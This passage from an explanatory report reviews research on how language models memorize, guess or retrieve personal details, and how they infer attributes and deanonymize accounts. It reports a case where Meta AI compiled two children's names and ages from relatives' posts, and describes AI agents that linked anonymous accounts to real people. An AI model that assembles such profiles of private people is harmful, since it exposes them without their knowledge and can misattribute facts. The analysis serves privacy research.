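Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models on one million sequences of 128 tokens, going through each collection once. The total, about 128 million tokens, is less than a seven-hundredth of Hubble's smaller corpus. By the exact continuation test, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters memorized 0.015% of the sequences from general web text, 4.1% of those from chatbot conversations and 4.6% of those from emails. These figures exclude text the model could complete before fine-tuning.

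Much of the memorized text in the chats and emails was duplicated or followed a template, such as a standard disclaimer, so these figures don't mean that one chat in 25 gives away a secret. Larger models again memorized more. In a family of models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, memorization grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, so a model ten times as large would memorize roughly 2.5 to 7 times as much. The 14B model also memorized almost everything that the smallest one did.

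How often a personal detail is repeated can be a poor guide to whether a model will memorize it when the model is never trained to predict that detail. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries. The summaries contained people's names, but the plans the models learned to write did not. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often a model later produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times larger. The researchers counted any name from the records that the model produced, even in answer to a prompt about someone else, so the model could produce common names by chance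 and have them counted.

Fine-tuning had mixed effects in the same study. Given the text before each name and the name's first letter, a 1B model produced the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and between 29 and 91 times after it, depending on the training run. For an 8B model, the number fell from 83 to 48. The models got some names right before they had trained on the records, so a correct name did not always come from fine-tuning.

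Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that repetition sometimes has so little effect because a model may not store a detail it can predict in another way. They put invented customer names and four-digit codes in questions to a bank and trained a 20-billion-parameter model to include the code in its answer. When the code was visible in the question during training, the model learned to copy it and stored almost nothing. After 64 repetitions, its median exposure was still below 1.2 when tested with the code hidden. Exposure measures how highly the model ranks the correct code among all 10,000 possible codes, and a code ranked in the middle scores about 1. When the code was hidden during training, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 within 16 repetitions.

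Timing also had a less simple effect than in Hubble. Codes that appeared in the last fifth of fine-tuning left the strongest trace when training adjustments stayed the same size, but the weakest when the adjustments shrank towards the end, as they do in many training schedules. A code's exposure also depended on the other planted codes. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the codes appeared equally often, but reached the maximum when the data also included codes that were repeated more often. This resembles Nguyen and colleagues' finding that practice at memorizing makes later memorization faster.

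In ordinary training on forum text, the model has to predict every word of the nurse's post, including "Leeds". The earlier words don't reveal it, so storing it is one way to reduce the loss. If a reply on the same page repeats "Leeds", the model may predict it by copying from the post, and the repetition may add little to what the model stores. The model can't copy this way when another site quotes the post, because the original isn't there.

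## How often do models repeat personal details, and when is it only a guess?

In early 2026, two research teams measured how often language models reproduce real contact details from their training data. The largest model completed about one in five email addresses in one study and about one in a hundred in the other. In the second study, the model could have guessed nearly all of the addresses it completed from the prompt alone. The nurse's post contains no contact details, so the closest evidence for someone like her is a test in which ordinary people checked what a model would write about them.

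### Contact details in the Pile

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the Pile, a public corpus of 383 billion tokens that includes research papers, patents, subtitles and web pages. The Pythia models were trained on this corpus, so the researchers could look up the exact words before any personal detail, give them to a model, and test whether it produced that detail next.

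Their software searched for email addresses, IP addresses, and American and Canadian phone numbers. It made many mistakes, especially with phone numbers. For example, 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, looks like a phone number with a Dallas area code. The team checked samples by hand and used the error rates to estimate how many real details the corpus contains.

| Type of detail | Matches found | Estimated genuine details |
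|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million |
| Phone numbers without the +1 country code | 1.3 million | 278,000 |
| Phone numbers with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 |

The estimates leave out anything the software missed, including phone numbers from the rest of the world.

The hand check also gave the team 483 genuine details to test. For each one, they gave the model up to 80 tokens of the original text before the detail and checked whether it continued with the exact detail. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the details. The rates for each type imply that it got 42 of 214 email addresses right (20%), 18 of 127 IP addresses (14%) and 6 of 142 phone numbers (4%). The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% of all the details.

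Larger models generally scored higher, as in the Hubble experiment. But the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters had identical scores for email and IP addresses, and scores for phone numbers did not rise steadily with size.

The 13.6% figure is the rate for the sample, not for the Pile as a whole. The sample contained more than half as many phone numbers as email addresses, but the Pile has about 40 times as many email addresses as phone numbers. Weighting each type by how common it is in the Pile would raise the figure to about 18%. It would still be wrong to conclude that the model can recite a fifth of the 12.6 million email addresses, because the team sampled five kinds of source separately and the rates may differ between them.

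Subramani and colleagues also gave credit for near misses. They divided the number of character edits needed to correct the model's answer by the length of the true detail, then subtracted the result from 1. With only 10 tokens of preceding text, the largest model averaged 0.34. They take this as a sign of widespread memorization, but a model can score high without having memorized anything about the person. If the true address is j.shaw@example.com and the model writes support@example.com, the score is 0.61 because the two addresses have the same ending.

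The models reproduced area codes about five times as often as whole phone numbers. An area code alone can suggest where someone lives, but a model could also guess a local area code from an address earlier in the document.

### When the prompt gives away the answer

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate memorization from this kind of guessing. They tested three models trained on mC4, a public multilingual web corpus, using about 48,750 examples in 32 languages. Each example came from a passage containing an email address, a phone number and usually only one person's name. They gave the models the 100 tokens before each detail and counted a success if the continuation included the full detail.

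| Model size | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million parameters | 0.23% | 0.03% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| 13 billion | 1.08% | 0.23% |

They then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. Their measure, which they call overlap, ignores capital letters and punctuation, finds the longest unbroken run of characters that the answer and the prompt have in common, and divides its length by the length of the answer:

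overlap = length of the longest shared run ÷ length of the answer

For an email address, they calculate this separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain without its ending (such as ".com"). They then average the two, giving more weight to the longer part. The addresses below are invented.

| Prompt | True address | Overlap before the @ | Overlap in the domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
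| Ann Shaw, www.example.com, email: | ann.shaw@example.com | 7/7 | 7/7 | 1.00 |
| Ann Shaw, www.example.com, email: | nightowl7@example.com | 1/9 | 7/7 | 0.50 |
| Ann Shaw, email: | nightowl7@example.com | 1/9 | 1/7 | 0.13 |

Anyone could guess the address in the top row from the prompt, so completing it does not show that a model memorized it. The prompt in the bottom row gives almost no help, so a correct answer there would be strong evidence of memorization.

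In the 13-billion-parameter model, correct email addresses had an average overlap with the prompt of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for incorrect ones. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate for email addresses fell close to zero. Correct phone numbers also had high overlap, usually because the prompt already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed by one or two digits. Half of the 118 correct phone numbers were in French text, which contained many near-identical numbers.

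The study's most convincing evidence comes from 16,826 examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the model completed these addresses about as often as the ones it had trained on. It couldn't have memorized addresses outside its training data, so it must have guessed them, and it probably guessed most of the others it completed too.

When the researchers prompted the largest model with little more than a person's name, it recovered about 0.06% of email addresses and almost no phone numbers. About four-fifths of the correct addresses were Gmail accounts, mostly ones that closely matched the person's name. When the researchers asked for email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone, the models rarely produced real ones. Many of the addresses were generic, beginning with "info@" or "service@".

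The overlap measure can exclude addresses that a model has memorized. In the middle row of the table, the prompt reveals the domain but contains nothing that suggests "nightowl7". A model that completed this address would almost certainly have memorized it, but a cutoff of 0.5 would exclude the example. The models could also write only 15 tokens, so they could not complete very long addresses. Even under strict conditions, the rate was not quite zero, because the largest model recovered one email address from a Belarusian page with no measured overlap, which is hard to explain as a guess.

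### Why the two rates differ

Differences in training corpora probably aren't enough to explain the gap between the results. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, using emails from the energy company Enron that are part of that corpus. The model recovered only 0.95% of the addresses, which is close to their result for mC4 and far below the 20% that Subramani and colleagues found with a model of similar size and the same corpus.

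The choice of examples may matter more. Subramani and colleagues drew their sample from everything their software detected. An address in the footer of 1,000 pages has 1,000 chances of entering such a sample, and models are also most likely to memorize addresses that are repeated this often. Some of these addresses may belong to companies or software projects rather than individuals. Luo and colleagues looked for passages that linked contact details to a named person, which probably excluded many of the most widely copied addresses. Neither team reports success rates by number of copies, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

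Clues in the prompt explain another part of the gap. A research paper often gives an author's name just before the author's email address. Subramani and colleagues did not remove such clues or test their models on addresses from outside the training data, so some of the 42 correct email addresses may have been guesses. Their result for IP addresses is harder to dismiss, because nobody can work out an IP address from a person's name. But a model could have copied one from earlier in the same document, and some IP addresses are defaults that many home networks share.

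The models in the multilingual study also had to learn dozens of languages, which may have left less capacity for details from any one of them. The two rates measure different things. The success rate is about 20% for email addresses as they occur in a particular corpus, with all the original clues in place. It is about 1% for addresses linked to a named person, and lower still when counting only successes that require memorization.

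Neither study shows how often a model would repeat what the nurse wrote. Contact details are rare in posts like hers. Researchers can test for email addresses easily because each has only one correct form. People can describe the same job in many ways, so a search for exact matches would miss it if a model wrote "works on a hospital ward" instead of "nurse".

Overlap would not work well for ordinary prose either, because it compares characters, not meanings. The sentence "My patients kept me up all night" strongly suggests that the writer is a nurse or a doctor, but its overlap with the word "nurse" is only 0.2. To measure how often models memorize statements like this, researchers would need to compare real posts with similar ones the model had never seen. The chats planted in Hubble are a step toward this, but the people in them were invented.

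### Asking a model about your own name

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) had people check models' answers about their own everyday attributes. They first surveyed 155 adults living in the EU. Sixty per cent wanted a tool to show what a model might generate about them, and another 20% were possibly interested. Fewer than 5% thought a model could not answer personal questions about them. When asked why it might be able to, 68% said they had posted the information on social media, and 37% thought a model could guess accurately from patterns.

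On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated financial information as the most sensitive (9.4), followed by location (8.2) and health (8.1). They rated demographic information, such as gender and ethnicity, only 3.8 on average. Of 50 specific attributes, they were most concerned about a model generating their phone number, home and medical conditions.

The researchers then built the tool and gave it to 303 EU residents, including 105 people who used AI every day. Each participant entered a full name, chose three of the 50 attributes and typed in the true answers. For each attribute, the tool had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, complete the last word of a sentence about the named person. The sentence stopped after the first two letters of the true answer. The tool repeated this with 20 random pairs of letters as decoys and with up to five wordings. It adjusted for what the model would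 write about an unnamed person, ranked the answers mainly by how often they appeared, and showed the participant the top results.

Participants judged 45% of the top answers correct. The first eleven rows of the table list the attributes for which they judged at least 60% correct. The last column shows how often participants said they had seen the information online or posted it there.

| Attribute | Correct | Number correct | Online |
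|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 101 | 87% |
| Number of people killed | 88% | 7 | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 84% | 51 | 44% |
| Native language | 77% | 43 | 66% |
| Eye colour | 72% | 39 | 33% |
| Hair colour | 72% | 31 | 65% |
| Facial hair | 71% | 10 | 50% |
| Awards received | 67% | 2 | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 63% | 19 | 73% |
| Citizenship | 62% | 18 | 62% |
| Place of education | 60% | 6 | 50% |
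| Residence | 29% | 7 | 58% |
| Occupation | 7% | 2 | 83% |
| Date of birth | 4% | 2 | 49% |
| Medical condition | 0% | 0 | 33% |
| Phone number | 0% | 0 | 50% |

The count of eleven attributes overstates how much the model had learned about the participants. One attribute is the number of people the participant has killed, which is zero for almost everyone. Another, awards received, is based on two correct answers. Most of the rest have only a few common values or are easy to predict from a name.

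The model did badly on details that would reveal more about someone's life. It got two of 30 occupations right, although 25 of those participants said information about their job was online. It got none of the nine medical conditions or four phone numbers right. These samples are small because people rarely chose the attributes that had worried the survey participants most. The method also handled multi-word answers poorly, which may have lowered the score for occupations.

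Participants considered only 4% of the answers a violation of privacy, and the proportion was about the same for correct answers. This may partly reflect what they chose to test, since a correct hair colour gives someone less reason to worry than a correct diagnosis.

### Memory, names and majority guesses

A correct answer about a named person can come from memory, from the name or from a guess at the most common value. Suppose researchers ask a model for the native languages of 100 people, 40 of whom are native Polish speakers. A model that answers "Polish" every time gets 40 right. A model that uses people's names might get 80 right, because many names suggest a language. Only its answers about the other 20 people, whose names are misleading, could show whether it remembers anything about them. If it gets most of those right too, memory is a good explanation.

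Staufer and Morehouse report some evidence that models remember personal details. For details that participants had seen or put online, 61% of the answers were correct, compared with 32% for other details. But the two groups contain different kinds of attribute. Gender alone accounts for about a fifth of the details that were online, and a model can usually guess it from a first name. A fairer comparison would look at one attribute at a time, such as eye colour, and compare people who had posted photographs of themselves with people who hadn't.

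The model's accuracy was 50% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% for those who thought it did not. A name's rarity mattered much less, with accuracy of 46% for rare names and 50% for common ones. If the model were mostly recalling facts about individuals, accuracy should have been higher for rare names, because fewer people share them.

The models could have gotten many of the answers about sexual orientation right by guessing "heterosexual," since most people are. The researchers argue against this explanation because accuracy was also fairly high for less common traits, including blue eyes and being gay or lesbian. But some of the groups with these traits were tiny, and a few contained only one person.

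The two letters from the true answer can also stand out from the decoys. The decoys always contained at least one vowel, so they could not include "bl", "br" or "gr". For a participant with blue eyes, "bl" would usually be the only option on the list that matched the start of a common eye colour. This gives the right answer an advantage unrelated to the participant's name. Adjusting for what the model writes about an unnamed person should remove some of this advantage, but perhaps not all of it. A safer test would offer everyone the same choices, such as blue, brown, green and grey.

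Memory is a better explanation than guessing for answers about famous people. Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models on 100 public figures, and 62% of the names GPT-4o gave for their mothers were correct. For ordinary participants, it got one mother's name out of ten right. Nobody can reliably guess a mother's name from her child's name, even with the first two letters, so the model must have learned many of these names from text about the public figures.

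The researchers' own example is dates of birth, but those results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.83, meaning 83% of its selected answers counted as correct, but its recall, the share of true dates it found, was listed as zero. The matching software may have accepted fragments of dates.

A model asked about someone with a short public record is therefore more likely to make a plausible guess than to recall a fact. It might correctly say that the nurse is a woman who speaks English without having learned anything from her post. Correctly naming her diagnosis from her name alone would be much stronger evidence of memory, but none of the nine participants who tested a medical condition got a correct answer that way.

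None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The newest models in the audit of famous people, including GPT-5 and Grok-3, date from 2025, and the participants tested only GPT-4o. The larger commercial models did much better than the small open ones on public figures, so newer models may also know more about people with a modest public record. But developers may also have filtered out more personal details or trained newer models to refuse questions about them, and only a new audit could show which effect is larger.

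### Answers carry no label of origin

An invented answer looks the same as one that a model recalled, inferred or retrieved. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) conclude that memorization, inference and majority guesses are "indistinguishable from the output alone".

A model calculates the probability of the next token in the same way whether that token is likely because of one post, thousands of posts or a hint in the question. It has no list of the texts that led to each answer. It could add "I remember this from Reddit", but that statement would also be generated and could be just as wrong as the rest of the answer.

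A model's confidence in a personal detail doesn't reliably show whether the model is guessing. In the audit of eight models, several repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" as a person's handedness and "+1" as a phone number, with high confidence and little accuracy. Luo and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to an email address depended strongly on how much the address overlapped with the prompt, and the pattern was nearly the same for addresses inside and outside the training data. They also tried eight methods of membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a given text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the methods scored between 0.5 and 0.6. These researchers had access to the probabilities and the training data, which ordinary chatbot users normally don't have.

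Web search can make an answer's origin clearer if the chatbot links to the page it used. But a link shows only that the system fetched the page, and other claims in the same answer may still come from the model's parameters. Staufer and colleagues also point out that search results change, so the same question may get a different answer the next day. They want tools that check models to record the exact question, the model version and the date, and to show whether the answer stays the same when the question's wording changes.

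The person described usually learns even less than the person asking. If a colleague asks a chatbot about the nurse, the nurse gets no notice and does not see the answer. She could ask the same question herself, but a different wording, a later model or a web search might change the answer. She would also have to give her name, and perhaps the details that worry her, to the company that runs the model.

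A false answer can also harm the nurse. Many people share a name, and a model may combine facts about several of them. If it tells an employer that she has a criminal conviction that is really someone else's, she can't correct a claim she has never seen. The employer may assume that such a specific claim came from a record.

### Iruda and private messages

An early case in South Korea showed how people can lose track of where their personal messages go. In December 2020, the company Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot that played a 20-year-old student. It withdrew the chatbot the following month after complaints that some replies were hateful and others appeared to contain real people's names and addresses.

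Scatter Lab built its chatbot Iruda from private messages on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. People had uploaded these conversations to another Scatter Lab app, which analysed their relationships. In April 2021, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. The commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users to develop the chatbot, without removing names, phone numbers and addresses. The other people in those conversations may not have used the relationship app.

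Memorization may not explain the leaks from Iruda, which commentators often cite as a model that leaked its training data. According to the commission, Iruda chose its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. It could therefore have repeated someone's address by selecting a stored sentence. Users had no indication that a real person had once sent the reply to someone else.

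### The Meta AI family case

In September 2026, a mother in Utah posted a video of herself singing in the car with one of her two young daughters. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that the mother had not named the child in the video, or either daughter in her other posts on the account. When she looked at the video again on Facebook, Meta's AI was suggesting a question about who the child was.

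A mother selected a question that Meta AI suggested, and the answer named both her daughters. Another suggested question produced their ages and a timeline drawn from birthday posts and birth announcements. One post was a newborn photo that the child's grandmother had shared. TRT Haber's *Annenin paylaşımı Meta'yı değişikliğe zorladı* also describes details about the children's births and interests that came from relatives' old posts. Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026) reports that the system also brought up the mother's location.

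Retrieval best explains most of this. The answers referred to particular Facebook posts, which suggests that the system looked them up when the mother asked. The model also couldn't have trained on a video she had only just posted. It is much less likely that the model had memorized the girls' names, because it would have had to store details from a few family posts among billions of others.

The system probably did more than retrieve posts. It had to connect the child in the new video with the children in older posts, and may have worked out their ages from the dates of birthday messages. Each relative had revealed only a little, perhaps to a small circle of family and friends, but the system put the details together in seconds. Harrison Dupré writes only that the system "seemingly" compared information from the mother's page with other posts.

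In Tech Times UK's *'Are You F***ing Kidding Me?'* (2026), the mother says that the system also brought up a deleted photo, which a search of live posts should not find. The system might have used a stored copy, or a relative might have shared the same picture from another account. Memorization is also possible, but the reports do not contain enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. Meta said it had resolved the issue.

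The mother found out because she saw the suggested question when she returned to her own video. The grandmother, whose post supplied some of the answer, would not have known unless someone told her. If the answer came from retrieval, Meta could prevent it from recurring by blocking searches for children's details, and relatives could help by deleting their posts or restricting who can see them. Neither step would require changing what the model learned in training.

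## What can a model infer that a post never states?

In the Utah case, Meta's AI mostly gathered facts that relatives had already posted. A model can also use clues in a stranger's comments to infer facts that nobody posted, such as the person's age, city or job.

### How other people's posts supply the clues

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre, because other people had written about hook turns and Melbourne together. Training strengthens such links because they improve prediction. If a text begins "stuck waiting for a hook turn on", a model that connects the phrase with Melbourne predicts the next words better because it gives higher probabilities to Melbourne street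 names. The same process connects jobs with routines, regions with slang, and illnesses with particular complaints, so a model doesn't have to be designed for profiling to be capable of it. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), which inferred sensitive attributes from Reddit comments with relatively simple models, suggests that large models may learn these correlations as a side effect of training.

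Even the topic of a post is a clue to who wrote it. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, analysed 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter users who had described themselves in a survey. News and social issues made up 15.3% of the posts by authors aged 18 to 24, but 48.7% of those by authors aged 65 and over. If a reader knows that an author belongs to one of these two groups and considers them equally likely, one post about news or social issues makes the older group 3.2 times as likely as the younger, a probability of 76%. A second such post would raise it to 91% if the two were independent, but they aren't quite, since someone who writes about politics once will probably do it again. A language model's probabilities shift in a similar way as clues accumulate, although it doesn't do this calculation as a separate step.

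One person's disclosure helps expose others. A nurse who writes "I'm a nurse" in a post about handovers and twelve-hour shifts makes it easier for a model to recognise another nurse who mentions only the handovers. The second nurse can't delete the first one's post, and she may not realise she has given anything away. Wang and colleagues found that people were little better than chance at foreseeing such inferences.

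### The first large test

Staab and colleagues took 520 random Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016 in 381 subreddits where personal details were likely to come up. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording eight attributes of each user wherever they could work them out. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked for three guesses at each attribute. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time.

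| Attribute | Answers tested | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Sex supplies a quarter of the answers and is the easiest to guess. Without it, the overall rate would be about 81%.

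The test also covered only attributes that the researchers could infer with reasonable certainty. They tested 1,066 answers, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for eight attributes and 520 people. The 85.5% therefore shows how often GPT-4's answers matched a careful reader's when that reader could infer the attribute. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 could infer 85% of everyone's details. The researchers also placed about a quarter of their original labels at the easiest level, where comments tended to state the attribute directly.

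Still, GPT-4 inferred more than the writers stated. It located 55% of them even after anonymisation software had removed the place names that the software detected. The researchers also had advantages that they didn't give the models, such as a search engine and the names of the subreddits. They needed a subreddit's name to work out 51 of the attributes, but GPT-4 inferred many of these from the comments alone.

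### What later tests add

The most useful recent comparison is *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, September 2026), which tested three ways of profiling people with GPT-4o. On 269 invented people from SynthPAI, the collection that Wang and colleagues also used, all three methods inferred between 86.7% and 88.7% of the attributes correctly. The scoring was lenient, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the right age, and a broader region could count when the right answer was a city. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better.

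Khan and colleagues also used the real comment histories of 208 Reddit users who had given their age and sex in tags beside their usernames. The researchers removed comments that disclosed these attributes directly, which left 93,591 comments. The simplest method was to give the model a person's comments and ask for their age and sex. It got 92.1% of the answers right, even when the answers for seven people whose histories were too long for it to handle were counted as wrong. The researchers' method handled all 208 histories and got 80.8% of ages and 88.5% of sexes right. The third method, from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), got only 57% right because it failed on many of the longer histories.

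For a typical correct answer, the researchers' method cited about 3% of a person's posts. Those posts alone were enough to infer the attribute 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of randomly chosen posts. Someone with 450 comments might therefore reveal their age in about a dozen of them.

In other cases no single post is enough. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 invented social media users with ten illustrated posts each. Of the 781 attributes that the posts revealed, 63.4% required a reader to combine posts, such as a delivery screenshot with part of a map, a favourite snack shop and a station on the way home. The researchers' best system scored 0.55 out of 1 on a scale that gives more credit for precise answers and sensitive attributes. A language model planned which clues to put in which posts, so the 63.4% doesn't show how often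 real people reveal themselves this way, and the researchers did not design the test to measure that.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the model. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models, which anyone can download, were only about 50% accurate with no defence in place.

### Who decides what the right answer is?

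An accuracy figure is only as good as the answers behind it, and these studies got their answers in different ways.

| Study | Whose posts | Source of the right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | 520 Reddit users | The researchers' reading of the comments | 85.5%, eight attributes |
| Khan and colleagues | 269 invented people | Labels checked by people | 86.7–88.7%, eight attributes |
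| Khan and colleagues | 208 Reddit users | The users' own tags | 57.0–92.1%, age and sex |

When researchers supply the correct answers, a model can score well by sharing their assumptions. The annotators for *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) judged gender partly from first names and race mainly from people's appearance in selfies. A model that makes the same guess is marked correct even if the person would disagree. Checking against a second model has a similar weakness, because two models can agree by sharing a stereotype. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), two small models agreed on authors' demographics 79% of the time when they could see profile descriptions and 70% when they couldn't.

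Researchers test models on invented people partly because they have few alternatives. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, created SynthPAI because the field lacked suitable public datasets, and Staab and colleagues kept their labelled Reddit profiles private to protect the people in them. With invented people, researchers can share the data, repeat each other's tests and compare methods without exposing anyone. But language models wrote the posts, and may have included clues that other language models are likely to pick up. One SynthPAI writer's pride in sorting laundry, for example, is supposed to reveal that they are single. A high score on such posts is good evidence that a model can read these clues, but weak evidence about how many real people leave them.

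A model can also be right by luck. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, separates the two parts of an accuracy score:

accuracy = (share of answers the text supports × share of those the model gets right) + share it gets right by guessing

Suppose people's posts contain enough evidence to answer 40 of 100 questions. A model gets 36 of these right, then guesses the other 60 and gets 30 right. Its accuracy is 66%, but only 36 of its 66 correct answers came from the posts. In Al Ameen's test on 16 invented companies, choosing the most common answer accounted for most of every system's score. Guessing accounted for an even larger share on 16 invented people.

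Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, correct for what a model could guess without the text. If the model gives the right answer a probability q without the text and p with it, the score is (p − q)/(1 − q), with a minimum of zero. Going from 50% to 90% scores 0.8. They also compared pairs of edited texts to see which revealed more. Using a different model to make the inferences changed the result in 124 of 504 comparisons. Only five of these changes reversed the order, and in the rest a clear difference appeared or disappeared.

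### How a few details single someone out

Knowing someone's sex or age does little harm by itself, but combining details quickly reduces the number of people they could describe. Suppose a city has 800,000 residents, roughly as many as Leeds. The shares below are illustrative.

| Detail | Share of people who match | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 1 in 2 | 400,000 |
| Aged 27 | 1 in 60 | 6,667 |
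| Nurse | 1 in 50 | 133 |
| Works nights | 1 in 4 | 33 |

Multiplying the shares wrongly treats the details as independent, as if nursing were as common among men as among women. If nine in ten nurses are women, knowing that a nurse is female rules out few people, and about 60 women remain instead of 33. Either way, the group is small enough that one more fact, such as a recent move back to her mother's house, might leave only a handful.

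The best-known estimates use official records. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender single out 87% of Americans. In 2019, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye used a statistical model to estimate that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Their estimate assumes that someone has all 15 correct values and a named record to match them against. Posts usually give fewer and vaguer details.

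Inferred details are also less reliable than recorded ones. Suppose the nurse had not stated her sex, age, occupation or city, and a model had to infer all four with GPT-4's accuracy in the Reddit test. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right only 47% of the time. The narrowed-down group would not include her if any of them were wrong.

### Linking an account to a person

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues reported how often models could identify the person behind an account, not just infer their attributes. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then had an AI agent with web access try to identify each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly gave no answer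 for the rest, so 90% of its identifications were correct. It did less well on two small groups of Reddit users, identifying 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers.

For larger tests, the researchers had models match accounts from a fixed list, using clues that included places, professions, interests and opinions about films. The table shows coverage, which is the share of people the system matched correctly. The researchers made the system cautious enough that 99% of its matches were right. The older method compares structured data, such as lists of skills or film ratings.

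| Task | Accounts to choose from | Coverage | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's comments in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later comments, with a year's gap | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

People who wrote more were easier to match. In the film test, at 90% precision, coverage was 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

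These people may have been easier to identify than most. Someone who links to their LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide, and two halves of one Reddit account are more alike than a main account and a secret one. The researchers' most realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists they tried and got two wrong, but the researchers had to judge by hand whether the identifications were correct.

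Everyone in the main matching tests also had a second account on the list. A real search would include many people who don't, and each is an opportunity for a false match. The effect on precision is:

precision = mT / (mT + mW + (1 − m)F)

Here m is the share of people who have a match on the list. Of those people, T is the share whom the system matches correctly, and W is the share whom it matches to the wrong account. F is the share of people without a match for whom the system names someone anyway. Suppose T is 50% and both W and F are 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is 98%. If only one person in 100 has a match, precision falls to 33%.

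Lermen and colleagues estimate that when only one in 10,000 people has a match, a more cautious version of the system could still identify 9% of those matches at 90% precision. By their formula, the system could then make a false match for at most about one in a million people who have none. They tested 5,000 such people, which is far too few to establish so low a rate.

Memorization could also have helped, since the models had probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit. But results improved when the models spent longer reasoning, which would be surprising if they were relying only on memory. The researchers also doubt that LinkedIn profiles are in most training data.

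### When the inference is wrong

At 90% precision, one in ten people the system names is the wrong person. If the account's posts describe a mental illness or insult an employer, someone who didn't write them may face the consequences.

A model's wrong inferences may be mostly about people who are unusual for their group, and high overall accuracy can hide this. If nine in ten nurses are women, a model that predicts every nurse is a woman will be 90% accurate but wrong about every male nurse.

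Models can also treat clues about one person as clues about another. Duong and colleagues found this problem in texts that describe several people. In the nurse's post, a model could easily attribute the mother's diagnosis to the nurse. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people judged attributes that a model had inferred from conversations. The paper lists other possible faults, such as mistaking a temporary situation for a lasting trait or building a strong claim from several weak clues.

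In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), most of the models' errors about occupation and interests were between similar categories. Mistaking a nurse for a care assistant may not matter to an advertiser but could matter to a lender.

Links between wording and identity can affect people even when nobody asks a model to infer anything. Pagan and colleagues had three models recommend posts without giving them any information about the authors. The models over-represented authors aged 65 and over by 3.5 percentage points and under-represented Black authors by 1.6 to 2.7 points. For two of the three models, the gap for Black authors was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for topic, length and style. Much of that gap may therefore have come from the kinds of posts the models tend to recommend, but Black authors still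 lost readers.

### Couldn't a detective always do this?

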